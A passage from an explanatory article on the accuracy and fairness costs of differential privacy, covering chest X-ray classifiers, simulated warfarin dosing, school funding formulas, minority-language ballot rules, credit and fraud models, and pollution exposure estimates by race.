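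The difference between the two kinds of pretraining was much larger on the smallest collection, VinDr-CXR. It has 12,000 training images, and a single hospital is more likely to have that many labelled X-rays than 100,000. There, strict privacy cut the score of the model pretrained on photographs from 88.5 to 59.4, close to guessing, and that of the model pretrained on X-rays from 94.3 to 90.5. In the other collections, which have 78,000 to 138,000 training images, chest X-ray pretraining led by 10 to 15 points at ε ≤ 1.

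Loosening the budget from ε ≤ 1 to ε ≤ 9 raised the average score only from 82.1 to 83.0 for the model pretrained on chest X-rays and from 66.8 to 72.6 for the one pretrained on photographs. This recovered about a fifth of the loss at ε ≤ 1 for the first model and a third for the second. In the formula for simpler models, the unavoidable loss is proportional to 1/ε, so it would have fallen to about a ninth. Some of the loss in these networks may therefore have causes other than noise, such as clipping, which applies at every budget, or the lack of flipped and rotated copies of the images, which the researchers added only in non-private training.

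Training fewer weights worked better than loosening the privacy budget. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained network and trains small sets of extra weights. Under the formula for simpler models, training fewer weights should also reduce the loss. On the two collections tested, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and fine-tuned with LoRA at ε ≤ 1 scored 1.8 and 2.5 points below the fully fine-tuned non-private model, while full private fine-tuning had scored 3.8 and 5.5 points below it. LoRA helped the models pretrained on photographs even more, by 10 points on average, but they still scored below those pretrained on X-rays.

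The advantage of chest X-ray pretraining is partly specific to this experiment. MIMIC-CXR has the same five labels, and the pretrained network kept its final layer, so it could already classify them before private training began. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best model came from the first pass, and all seven had started from chest X-rays. The researchers also trained the networks pretrained on chest X-rays at half the learning rate of the others, so the comparison mixes the effects of starting point and learning rate. A hospital that wants to detect a disease missing from the pretraining labels would not have the same advantage, and the theory predicts the largest losses in this situation.

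Private models lost less accuracy at hospitals that had not supplied training data. The researchers trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, holding out each collection once. At ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on chest X-rays averaged 76.5, at most 3.8 points below the four pretrained models without privacy, which averaged between 78.5 and 80.3. One study in the 2025 review also found almost no change on outside data when ε varied from about 1 to 10. The ranking of private models by pretraining data can change when the new hospital is very different. The Aachen collection comes mostly from intensive care, and the MIMIC-CXR images come from emergency patients. When the researchers held Aachen out, the private model pretrained on photographs scored 67.4 and the one pretrained on X-rays scored 66.2.

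### Missed findings and false alarms

AUROC doesn't count the mistakes a doctor would see. For that a developer has to set a threshold above which the model flags an image. Sensitivity is the share of images with a finding that the model flags, and specificity is the share of images without the finding that it leaves alone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose thresholds on separate validation images. Their averages convert into missed findings per 1,000 images that have one, and false alarms per 1,000 images that don't:

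| Starting point | Missed, no privacy | Missed, ε ≤ 1 | False alarms, no privacy | False alarms, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 213 | 334 | 245 | 409 |
| Web images (DINOv3) | 224 | 271 | 223 | 366 |
| Chest X-rays | 190 | 221 | 219 | 279 |
| Chest X-rays, privately pretrained | 229 | 243 | 239 | 341 |

If 1,000 patients each have one X-ray with one finding, strict privacy makes the model pretrained on photographs miss 121 more findings than it would without privacy, and the model pretrained on chest X-rays miss 31 more. A hospital that has already decided on ε ≤ 1 would avoid 113 missed findings per 1,000 by choosing the chest X-ray model over the photograph model.

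False alarms rose more than missed findings did, and they matter most for uncommon conditions. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia, the non-private model pretrained on chest X-rays flags 278 images, 81 of them correctly. The private version, at ε ≤ 1, flags 329, 78 of them correctly. The private model pretrained on photographs flags 435, 67 of them correctly. Radiologists might start to ignore the flags if only about one in six or seven is correct.

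These figures are rough. They average over the five labels, one of which is "no finding", where a miss means the model failed to recognise a healthy X-ray. They count images, while a patient may have several. A hospital could also lower the threshold to catch more disease and accept more false alarms, so the split between the two kinds of error is partly a choice. And a doctor who reads the image may catch what the model misses. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say the models would need testing in clinical use before a hospital relied on them.

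Calibration, a common check, would have been misleading here. It measures whether predicted probabilities match real frequencies, for example whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to be ill. Strict privacy improved calibration, and the average calibration error of the model pretrained on chest X-rays fell from 17.2 to 8.4 percentage points. But the model trained from random weights had the lowest error at ε ≤ 1, 5.8 points, even though it could barely tell sick patients from healthy ones. A model can be well calibrated but useless for diagnosis if it gives everyone roughly the average risk.

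### The patients in the pretraining data

The X-rays that help so much in pretraining also come from patients, and private fine-tuning gives those patients no privacy guarantee. Calling the resulting model private would be the overclaim that VaultGemma's developers warned about.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much protecting the pretraining patients as well reduces accuracy. They pretrained on MIMIC-CXR with DP-SGD at ε = 7.93, which lowered the final AUROC by about 5 points at every privacy budget for fine-tuning. With fine-tuning at ε ≤ 1, the AUROC was still 4.0 points higher than with DINOv3 pretraining and 10.4 points higher than with ImageNet pretraining. Compared with a model trained without differential privacy, the loss is 5.1 points if only the hospital's own patients have a guarantee and 9.9 points if the pretraining patients have one too.

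Even then, the loose privacy budget gives the pretraining patients only a weak guarantee. The researchers did not report pretraining with a stricter budget, which would probably have lowered accuracy further. Private pretraining also helped only hospitals that fine-tune privately. When fine-tuning was not private, the privately pretrained model scored 1.3 points below DINOv3 on average.

The guarantee is weaker still for patients, because each ε in the study covers only one X-ray. The Aachen collection has 193,361 X-rays from 54,176 patients, about 3.6 each. The bound for a patient is ε multiplied by their number of images, so a model trained at ε = 1 per image gives the average patient a bound of about 3.6. An attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion could then reach about 80% instead of 23%. An intensive-care patient with ten X-rays would have a bound of 10. Sampling and clipping all of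 a patient's images together would give a guarantee per patient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues left that for future work, partly because VinDr-CXR doesn't record which images belong to the same person.

### Unequal accuracy loss

The idea that private training hurts small groups most goes back to experiments outside medicine. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for classes and groups with few examples. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. In 2021 Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues trained private models to predict deaths from hospital records and to read chest X-rays. These models were much less accurate than non-private ones, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on their predictions.

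Later experiments with pretrained models look more reassuring. In 2023 Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned pretrained models with differential privacy on four datasets, two of them medical. The private models came within a few percentage points of the best non-private models, and on the medical datasets the gaps between demographic groups were no wider.

The 2026 chest X-ray experiments fall between these results. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared model scores by sex and by age (under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 or older). The gap between the sexes averaged at most 1.9 points at ε ≤ 1. The gap between age groups was larger, from 3.6 to 7.2 points, and scores were usually lowest for the oldest patients. Strict privacy widened the age gap from 3.9 to 4.4 points for models pretrained on chest X-rays and from 5.0 to 6.2 for those pretrained on web images. It narrowed the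 gap from 6.6 to 6.2 for models pretrained on photographs, because privacy had damaged their accuracy for everyone.

The worst-off group's score is more informative than the gap between groups. Privacy lowered that score by 5.9 points for the model pretrained on chest X-rays, compared with 5.1 overall, and by 15.6 points for the model pretrained on web images, compared with 12.5 overall. A buyer who asked only whether a model treats groups equally would prefer the one with random weights, which had the narrowest age gap (3.6 points) but was close to guessing for every group.

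Differences in dataset size and pretraining help to explain the disagreement. Small datasets leave each group with fewer examples to outweigh the noise. The review found that private models for speech, a field with small datasets, disproportionately harmed some age groups. In an earlier study of a large chest X-ray collection, private training left the gaps by age and sex largely unchanged. Pretraining also matters, because a model that has already learned how disease looks in older patients has less to learn from the few in the private data. DeepMind's results depended on pretraining, and Suriyakumar and colleagues had shown that losses could be steep without it.

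The third difference is that the X-ray experiments compare large groups on common findings, while Feldman's theory concerns one-off cases. A quarter of the images in the CheXpert and PadChest collections come from patients of about 74 or older, so older patients aren't rare there. Chest X-ray models are also known to perform unevenly across ages even when trained without differential privacy. The extra half-point in the age gap is therefore weak evidence about patients with rare diseases, whose results the averages would hide. The collections' curated lists don't record race, and the 2026 experiments didn't test combinations such as older women.

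### Warfarin doses in a simulated trial

An accuracy score can't show whether a worse model would hurt patients, because doctors may correct its errors in time. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, examined this question for warfarin, which prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too high a dose causes bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, so doctors start with a standard dose, test the blood regularly and adjust.

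Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for about 54% of the variation in the dose people need. A model that uses a patient's genetic data can improve the first dose, but it has to be trained on the genetic records of earlier patients. Fredrikson and colleagues trained linear regression models on 2,644 patients from an international dataset and kept 853 others for testing. These models predict the dose as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics.

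They made the models private in two ways. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises. The other builds noisy histograms of the patients' characteristics, generates artificial patients from them and fits an ordinary regression to those. For each method they produced 100 models at each of five budgets, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 100. They then ran simulated trials, modelled on a real one:

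1. Draw a patient from the 853 and build a mathematical model of how that person's body would respond to warfarin, based on genes and other characteristics.
2. Choose the dose for the first two days by one of three rules: the standard 10 mg a day, twice the dose that the non-private model predicts, or twice the dose that a private model predicts.
3. Simulate clinic visits up to day 90. At each visit a dosing protocol adjusts the dose according to how fast the blood clots. The model's prediction still influences doses up to day 7, and from day 8 everyone follows the same protocol.
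4. Convert the simulated clotting levels into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using rates from an earlier pooled analysis of people on warfarin.

The comparison is with patients who received the standard dose. The table shows the changes that were statistically significant for private regression and for the histogram method, along with the cases where the researchers found no clear change:

| ε | Private regression | Private histograms |
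|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes, bleeding and deaths |
| 5 | More strokes, bleeding and deaths | More strokes and deaths, no clear change in bleeding |
| 20 and 100 | Fewer strokes and deaths, no clear change in bleeding | Slightly fewer of all three |

The largest increase in risk was 26%, which would raise the number of patients suffering an outcome from 100 in 10,000 on the standard dose to 126 in 10,000. The harm appeared even though the private model influenced only the first week of a 90-day treatment. At ε ≤ 5, a hospital would have done better by giving everyone 10 mg, which requires no patient data.

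Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked the models. Someone who knows a patient's stable warfarin dose and details such as age and height can use the model to guess the patient's genetic variants. For the gene VKORC1, guesses made with a non-private model were right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guesses based only on how common each variant is. Private regression at ε ≤ 1 prevented accurate guesses but also harmed the simulated patients. Fredrikson says in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy* that the team "couldn't strike a balance."

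The harm to treatment depended heavily on the private method. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with the same patients and simulated trial. They trained the regression normally, with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, and added noise once to the finished coefficients. Adding noise this way fails for neural networks, but researchers can tightly bound one patient's effect on the coefficients of a penalised linear regression, and the noise they need shrinks as the number of patients grows.

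At ε = 0.2, the new model's squared error was 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the private regression from 2014. Its accuracy was close to that of a non-private model even at ε = 0.1, and the simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were much lower than with the older method. The 2014 result showed that two particular methods harmed patients, but not that every private dosing model would.

Choosing settings privately also reduced accuracy. In one version, Wu and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and picked the best privately. This required splitting the patients into 25 parts, which left little more than 100 patients to train each candidate model. This version needed ε = 0.3 to be accurate. The version that reached ε = 0.1 took its settings from theory rather than from patient data, so it could train on every patient. A developer who tests many settings on private data without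 accounting for those tests would report a better score and understate ε.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) further supports adding noise to the finished coefficients. In its test on the warfarin data, a moderate amount of noise limited inference of VKORC1 while keeping prediction error satisfactory. The test did not simulate patients, however.

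The more accurate models were also easier to attack. At ε = 0.2, the attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly 45% of the time with Wu and colleagues' model and 35% with the older one, no better than guessing without a model. Wu and colleagues also found that the attack improved as they added training data, because the model came closer to the true relationship between genes and dose. They argue more generally that if an accurate model reveals how genes affect the dose, any private method that produces an accurate model will reveal it too.

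Researchers disagree about whether this is a privacy failure. Frank McSherry, a co-author of the 2006 paper that defined differential privacy, responded to inference attacks on machine learning in a 2016 blog post, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists beside the warfarin attack. The standard defence of differential privacy, which also applies to the smoker and his insurer, is that the link between genes and doses is a fact about people in general and holds for patients who never joined the study. The 2014 figures support much of this defence. The attack was up to 22 percentage points better than guessing, but only about 4 points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others.

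On that view, a hospital can judge the 2015 model by its accuracy and its ε, and the model does well on both. Patients may still object that a stranger can guess their genes from their prescription. Differential privacy can't remove that risk from an accurate model. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that where privacy and usefulness conflict so directly, strict control over who can use the model may be the best solution.

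## Funding and benefit decisions recomputed with private data

Researchers have estimated how often noise would cause wrong funding and benefit decisions by repeatedly applying real rules to noisy counts and comparing the results with those from the original counts. A school district that loses a grant because of a noisy count may have to wait a year for the next one, whereas doctors can correct a wrong warfarin dose at the next blood test.

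### A grant with a cut-off

Suppose a school district receives a grant if it has at least 10 eligible children. One district has 12, and the agency publishes the count with Laplace noise of scale 2, so ε = 0.5. The district loses its grant whenever the noise falls below −2, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−2/2), or 18%. A district with 8 children has the same 18% chance of receiving a grant it doesn't qualify for. A district d children away from the cut-off gets the wrong decision with probability ½ × e^(−εd), so a district with 15 children loses its grant 4% of the time and one with 20 loses it 0.3% of the time.

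Averaging over several years reduces the risk. If the true count stays at 12 and the agency adds fresh noise each year, the average of three published counts falls below 10 about 10% of the time, and the average of five about 6%. Averaging published figures is post-processing, so it doesn't increase the privacy loss. But a child who appears in three yearly counts has a total ε of 1.5. Keeping that total at 0.5 would require noise of scale 6 each year, and the three-year average would then fall below 10 about 32% of the time. Averaging also delays help. A district whose count has just doubled from 6 to 12 has a three-year average of 8, so it gets nothing even with exact counts, and noise usually doesn't change that.

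A softer cut-off makes the mistakes smaller but more frequent. Suppose the agency pays nothing for 5 children or fewer, a tenth of the grant for each child above 5, and the full grant for 15 or more. The district with 12 children should now receive 70% of a grant, and it gets nothing only 1.5% of the time. But its payment is usually somewhat wrong, and the average error is 17.5% of a full grant, barely below the 18.4% under the hard cut-off.

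*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021) shows when such errors average out. If an agency pays $500 per eligible child, a district's payment is wrong in any given year but right on average, because noise raises the count as often as it lowers it. If the payment formula is curved, the average payment is also wrong, by roughly half the variance of the noise times the curvature. A hard cut-off is an extreme case of a curved formula. Dividing a fixed sum by a noisy total also makes the formula curved, and the US government funds poor school districts this way.

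### School funding

Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act supports schools with many children from poor families. It paid out $14.4 billion in 2015, including $6.5 billion in basic grants. A district's share of the basic grants depends on its number of eligible children, weighted by its state's spending per pupil, as a fraction of the same figure summed over all districts. Abowd and Schmutte, who treat the choice of ε as a decision for society, also used Title I as an example. In their simplified version, each eligible child brings a fixed amount and the total can vary. When the total is fixed, an overpayment to one district reduces the others' grants.

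Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, recomputed the basic grants with noisy counts. The exact numbers of eligible children were unavailable, so they used the numbers eligible for free school lunches in 15,650 districts. They tested the Laplace mechanism and a more elaborate method called DAWA, which adds noise to the total for a group of districts and then divides the result evenly among them. Both methods replaced negative counts with zero. For Michigan's 888 districts, Pujol and colleagues reported these average changes under the Laplace mechanism:

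| ε | Smallest districts | Largest districts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times their true share | 0.001% less |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.05% less |
| 0.001 | 500 times | 50% less |

Small districts gained because replacing negative counts with zero inflates small counts. For example, if 100 districts have 10 eligible children each and one district has 9,000, then at ε = 0.01 the small districts' published counts average about 55, and the total rises from 10,000 to about 14,500. The large district's count is right on average, but its share of the money falls from 90% to about 62%.

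The multiples that Pujol and colleagues give for the smallest districts look too high. They report 8 eligible children in Michigan's smallest district. With negative counts removed, the Laplace mechanism would give that district an average count of about 10 at ε = 0.1 and 504 at ε = 0.001, which is 1.3 and 63 times the true count. Small districts do gain from the noise, and Fioretto and colleagues found the same pattern in New York, where some large districts received up to $42,000 less than they should have.

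In dollars, the losses were concentrated in a few large districts. At ε = 0.001, the worst-hit Michigan district lost about $31,000 per million dollars allocated in the state, while no district gained more than $837 per million. At ε = 0.1, the largest loss was $32 per million, and the average errors of all the districts added up to $1,606 per million. Florida has 74 districts, most of them larger than Michigan's, and its grants hardly changed at ε = 0.1. In Michigan, DAWA did worse than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.001, DAWA gave some districts 555 times their share and others a tenth of theirs, and 381 districts were in at least one pair where the district with more eligible children got less money.

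Pujol and colleagues also designed a remedy that changes the formula and leaves the published counts alone. It adds a safety margin to every district's count and subtracts a larger one from the total, so that with 95% probability no district receives less than its true share. In Michigan, this required 8.2% more money at ε = 0.1, or $82,000 per million, to prevent average errors of $1,606 per million. At ε = 0.001, it required more than five times the original budget. Comparing the extra spending with average errors slightly understates the remedy's benefit, because it also protects districts from bad luck in a single year. Even so, it is an expensive way to protect them.

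### Ballots in minority languages

Under Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act, a county or town must provide election materials in a minority language if more than 10,000 of its voting-age citizens, or more than 5% of them, speak that language and have limited English. The illiteracy rate of this group must also exceed the national average. In 2016 the Census Bureau found that 263 of about 8,000 jurisdictions met these conditions for at least one language.

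Pujol and colleagues examined the rule for Spanish-language ballots in 5,180 jurisdictions, 175 of which qualified. They ran each method 1,000 times at each privacy budget. The table shows the share of the 175 that were classified correctly in more than 95% of runs, and how often the worst-off jurisdiction kept its ballots.

| ε | Laplace, share above 95% | Laplace, worst-off | DAWA, share above 95% | DAWA, worst-off |
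|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 95% | 99% | under 25% |
| 1 | 92% | 55% | 87% | under 25% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 37% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% | 22% | 0% |

With the Laplace mechanism, how often a qualifying jurisdiction keeps its benefit depends on how far it is from the cut-off. At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over 4 million people, kept its Spanish ballots every time, while Knox County in Texas, with under 4,000, kept them 63% of the time. With a single cut-off, a qualifying jurisdiction loses its benefit at most half the time, but a rule with several conditions can raise that rate. For example, if noise leaves each of two conditions with an independent 60% chance of being met, both are met only 36% of the time.

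DAWA failed for a different reason. It sometimes groups a qualifying place with places that don't qualify and evens out their counts. UMass Amherst's press release *Protecting privacy while avoiding unfairness in data-based decisions such as U.S. Census* gives the example of a community with many more Spanish speakers than its neighbours. More runs don't help such a community, because the error always lowers its count. Some qualifying jurisdictions lost their ballots in every run, even though DAWA's counts were about as accurate overall as the Laplace mechanism's at ε = 0.1 and 30% more accurate at ε = 0.01. An agency that chose its method by average accuracy would have picked DAWA, which disenfranchised more voters.

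The remedy was to use the noisy counts and the known distribution of the noise to estimate the probability that a jurisdiction qualifies, and to provide ballots whenever that probability exceeds a level that policymakers choose. At ε = 1, the ordinary rule gave the worst-off qualifying jurisdiction its ballots 54% of the time and also gave ballots to 334 jurisdictions that didn't qualify. The adjusted rule could raise the 54% to 80%, but with 870 such mistakes. A government could reasonably accept this, since unnecessary ballots cost money but voters who can't read a ballot may lose their vote. The remedy requires the agency to publish the distribution of its noise, and it wouldn't work with DAWA, whose errors depend on the data.

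### Seats in parliament

The third rule that Pujol and colleagues tested allocates the 543 seats of India's lower house among 35 states and territories. They used 1971 populations and the Laplace mechanism, and gave each one its exact share rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of one seat.

Noise made this allocation fairer by one measure. A state entitled to 2.4 seats always gets 2 when the counts are exact. With noise it sometimes gets 3, so its average over many runs can move closer to 2.4. For values of ε between about 0.0000014 and 0.00038, the states' average seat numbers were closer to their exact shares than they were without noise. But a country allocates its seats only once, and the gap within a single run between the most over-represented and most under-represented states grew as ε fell.

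Such small budgets would be strange for a national parliament, but they show how noise could affect smaller populations at larger budgets. Noise affects a population of 1,000 at ε = 0.1 as much as it affects a population of one million at ε = 0.0001, and a school board might divide its seats among districts of about 1,000 people.

### Errors already in the counts

Pujol and colleagues treated the original counts as the truth, but the government's counts of poor children are estimates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quantifying Relative Error in the School District Estimates* reports their typical error as a share of the estimate. The median district error was 67% for districts with under 2,500 residents, 35% for those with 5,000 to 10,000, and 15% for those above 65,000. These figures come from the 2009 method, and the Bureau treats them as an approximate upper limit on the error in its improved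 2010 estimates.

In the earlier example, a district has 12 eligible children and the cut-off is 10. If the district's estimate has a typical error of 67%, or 8 children, and the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate falls below the cut-off about 40% of the time even without added noise. Noise raises that chance to about 41% at ε = 0.5 and about 44% at ε = 0.1. The 18% risk in the original example applies only if the agency knows the exact count.

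In *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy* (*Science*, 2022), Ryan Steed, Terrance Liu, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Alessandro Acquisti compared the effects of ordinary data error and privacy noise on Title I grants. They simulated errors in the Census Bureau's poverty estimates, recalculated the grants, and added up the money that districts lost relative to their official entitlements. They then repeated the calculation with privacy noise added at ε = 0.1. Ordinary data error cost districts $1.06 billion, and privacy noise increased that loss by about $51 million, or 4.8%. The existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups.

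The size of the existing error depends on the method. Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, objected that Steed's team had simulated the unknown true counts by scattering them around the published estimates. An extreme estimate is often extreme partly by accident, so a better guess at the truth pulls each estimate towards a common baseline. They tried two ways of doing this:

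| Method | Lost through data error | With privacy noise as well | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed's team | $1.058 billion | $1.109 billion | 4.8% |
| Pull the counts towards zero | $1.060 billion | $1.110 billion | 4.7% |
| Pull the poverty rates towards the average rate | $2.385 billion | $2.429 billion | 1.8% |

The estimate of ordinary error more than doubles in the last row, while the extra loss from privacy stays between $44 million and $51 million. Each total has a standard error of $31 million to $44 million, so the extra loss is approximate. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, called the new method "a valuable improvement". The correction strengthens their main finding because privacy noise becomes an even smaller part of the total.

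A national total can still hide large effects on the smallest places, because they receive little of the money. The variances of independent errors add, so noise a third as large as the existing error increases the total error by about 5%, while noise of equal size increases it by 41%. The table combines the Census Bureau's figures with Laplace noise and shows the typical error as a percentage of the true count. It assumes that one resident in 30 is a poor school-age child.

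| Poor children in the district | Existing error alone | With noise at ε = 1 | With noise at ε = 0.1 | With noise at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 68% | 136% | 1,180% |
| 50 | 67% | 67% | 73% | 291% |
| 300 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 16% |

At ε = 0.1, the budget Steed's team used, privacy noise doubles the error in the smallest district and makes no visible difference in a district with 300 poor children. At ε = 0.01, noise makes up most of the error in both. Pujol and colleagues point out that the budget for a single funding formula may well be that small, because an agency has to divide its total budget among everything it publishes. Existing error in the estimates is a good reason to accept privacy noise only where the noise is clearly smaller, and noise is most likely to be as large as the existing error in the places with the worst estimates.

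Ordinary survey error also falls unevenly on groups within a place. In *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes*, Ko, Ziani and colleagues (2024) simulated a survey of 1% of Nebraska's residents. The income estimate for the whole population was within the target error, but the estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents had systematically larger errors than the estimate for white residents. Survey planners use earlier population counts to decide how many people to contact in each group. When Ko and colleagues made those counts private and removed the negative ones, small groups looked larger than they were, so planners would contact more of their members, and the gap in accuracy narrowed. The same bias that takes money from large school districts can therefore make a survey fairer.

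Steed's team also tested changes to the funding rules and found that they can reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy noise. In an interview for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), the researchers recommended multi-year averages. Steed's replication code, *Impacts of Uncertainty & Differential Privacy on Title I*, also covers different eligibility cut-offs, different total budgets, and "hold harmless" provisions, which limit how far a district's grant can fall from one year to the next. These provisions protect a district when a single count is too low, but a count that is too high also raises the district's minimum grant for the following year.

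Averaging estimates over several years reduces privacy noise more than it reduces some existing errors, because an agency can draw fresh noise every year while those errors repeat. The Census Bureau's 2009 estimates, for example, still relied partly on each district's share of county poverty in the 2000 census. An error in that share would have recurred every year, so averaging over the decade would not have removed it. Acquisti warned in Nextgov against generalising too far from the study, which covered one programme and one kind of noise.

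### Lending and fraud detection

There is less evidence on commercial decisions. Studies of private models for banks and lenders appeared in 2026, but they measured prediction accuracy and did not use the private scores to approve loans or block payments.

The most direct evidence on lending comes from *FSL-BDP* (Amed, Sen and Banerjee, 2026), which trained models to predict when borrowers will default, using real loans from two online lenders, LendingClub and Bondora, and from a US government programme for small businesses. It scored the models on how well they rank people, using a measure similar to AUROC on which guessing scores 50%. On 1.66 million LendingClub loans, a non-private model trained on all the data together scored 67.4%, while a version with standard differential privacy, at a privacy budget somewhere between 0.5 and 10, scored 61.0%. Privacy therefore removed over a third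 of the model's 17.4-point advantage over guessing.

Privacy lowered the score less, from 66.7% to 63.3%, when the lenders in each state trained the model jointly without pooling their records, a method called federated learning. On later Bondora loans, which were not in the training data, even the non-private model trained on pooled data scored only 54.2%. The private one scored 51.1%, which is almost useless for deciding who gets a loan.

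Amed and colleagues propose Bayesian differential privacy, a variant that scored slightly higher than standard differential privacy in most of the federated comparisons. It assumes that borrowers come from a known kind of population, and its guarantee is average-case rather than worst-case. Borrowers with unusual finances, who are the easiest to recognise, may therefore get less protection than the name suggests.

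In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 payments each, about 0.5% of them fraudulent. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.920 without differential privacy, 0.889 at ε = 50, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss 80 of every 1,000 frauds without differential privacy and 209 at ε = 1, with as many false alarms as missed frauds in each case.

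Yet a bank that trained only on its own payments scored 0.643 on average, even without privacy noise, because it had seen only some types of fraud. On these figures, a bank would catch more fraud by training with the other banks at ε = 1 than by training alone. The simulation exaggerates this benefit if real banks already see most types of fraud. Its payments and frauds also followed fixed rules, whereas real criminals change their methods. The privacy guarantee covers one payment at a time, so for a customer with 100 payments, ε is 100 times as large.

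A model already trained to work with noisy data may lose less accuracy. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested private models on 33 datasets in table form, the usual format for loan and payment records. Their model, PrivTab, learns from millions of simulated tables how to make predictions from noisy summaries. It beat private logistic regression and a private neural network at moderate and strict privacy levels, and its lead over the neural network was largest on small datasets. Because its training tables are simulated, PrivTab also avoids the problem with the chest X-ray models, which were pretrained on real patients' data without privacy protection.

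## Pollution, energy and local health estimates under added noise

Health and environmental agencies use counts for small places, as school funding formulas do, but usually turn them into rates or averages. A death rate divides deaths by residents. A group's average exposure to pollution weights the pollution in each neighbourhood by the number of group members who live there. An error in the population count therefore distorts the result even when death counts and pollution readings are exact.

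Suppose an illness strikes 4% of people a year, and privacy noise makes the population count wrong by five. One group has 50 members in a census tract (a neighbourhood of about 4,000 people on average), and another has 5,000 members. The table shows the estimated rate per 100,000:

| People in the group | Cases | True rate | Count 5 too low | Count 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4,000 | 4,444 | 3,636 |
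| 5,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,004 | 3,996 |

The same error of five people changes the small group's rate by about 10% and the large group's by 0.1%. A count that is too low raises the rate by more than a count that is too high by the same amount lowers it, so the small group's rate comes out 1% too high on average.

In a single year, chance affects the rate far more than the census noise does. A group that expects two cases may easily have none or four, and the typical random variation is 71% of the rate. Over ten years that variation falls to about 22%, because good and bad years offset each other. But the error of about 10% from the census noise can persist until the next census, because the Census Bureau draws the noise once a decade and yearly population estimates start from the census count.

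### Air pollution exposure by race

Estimates of a group's average pollution exposure can be wrong even if the group's total population is exact. In a hypothetical county with two neighbourhoods, the air contains 30 parts per billion of nitrogen dioxide (NO2) in one and 10 in the other. Four of the county's ten Black residents live in the polluted neighbourhood, so their average exposure is 18. If noise causes four of the others to be recorded there too, the average becomes 26, which is 44% too high. With 10,000 Black residents in the same proportions, moving four people changes the average by 0.04%. The estimate stays between 10 and 30, so the error is small for a pollutant that varies little across a county.

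The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and released demonstration data made by running the new system on the 2010 census. Singh (2023), in *How Differential Privacy Will Affect Estimates of Air Pollution Exposure and Disparities*, compared the August 2022 demonstration data with the original 2010 counts. She combined both with 2010 estimates of NO2, sulphur dioxide (SO2) and two sizes of airborne particles, PM2.5 and the coarser PM10. She then calculated average exposures by race for each tract and county from data on block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts.

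Exposure estimates changed most for Black residents, then for Asian, Latino and white residents. In counties with few Asian or Black residents, estimated NO2 exposure for those groups rose or fell by up to about 50%, but the changes disappeared for large groups. Singh attributes part of the pattern to post-processing that favours accurate counts for an area's largest racial group.

Singh also measured disparity, defined as the exposure of the worst-exposed racial group minus the average for everyone. The private counts understated the disparity for SO2 in both counties and tracts, and for PM2.5 in tracts, especially polluted ones. They overstated it for PM10 at both levels. The population errors were the same for all four pollutants, so the direction of the disparity error must depend on where each pollutant is concentrated. Analysts therefore can't apply the same correction to every disparity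 estimate.

A 50% error in a county with a handful of Black residents affects few people. It can still mislead an agency that ranks counties by the exposure of their Black residents, because the counties with the largest errors tend to end up at the top or bottom of the list. Singh also left out places where either version of the data counted nobody in a group, including those where the noise reduced a small group's count to zero.

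The original counts also contain errors, because before 2020 the Bureau protected records by swapping some households between places. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found the new system about as accurate as swapping, with relatively substantial errors where populations are small. If the two methods make independent errors of similar size, the typical difference between their counts is about 1.4 times the typical error in either one. Singh's article doesn't separate the two sources of error, so some of the changes she measured come from swapping.

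### Death rates by neighbourhood

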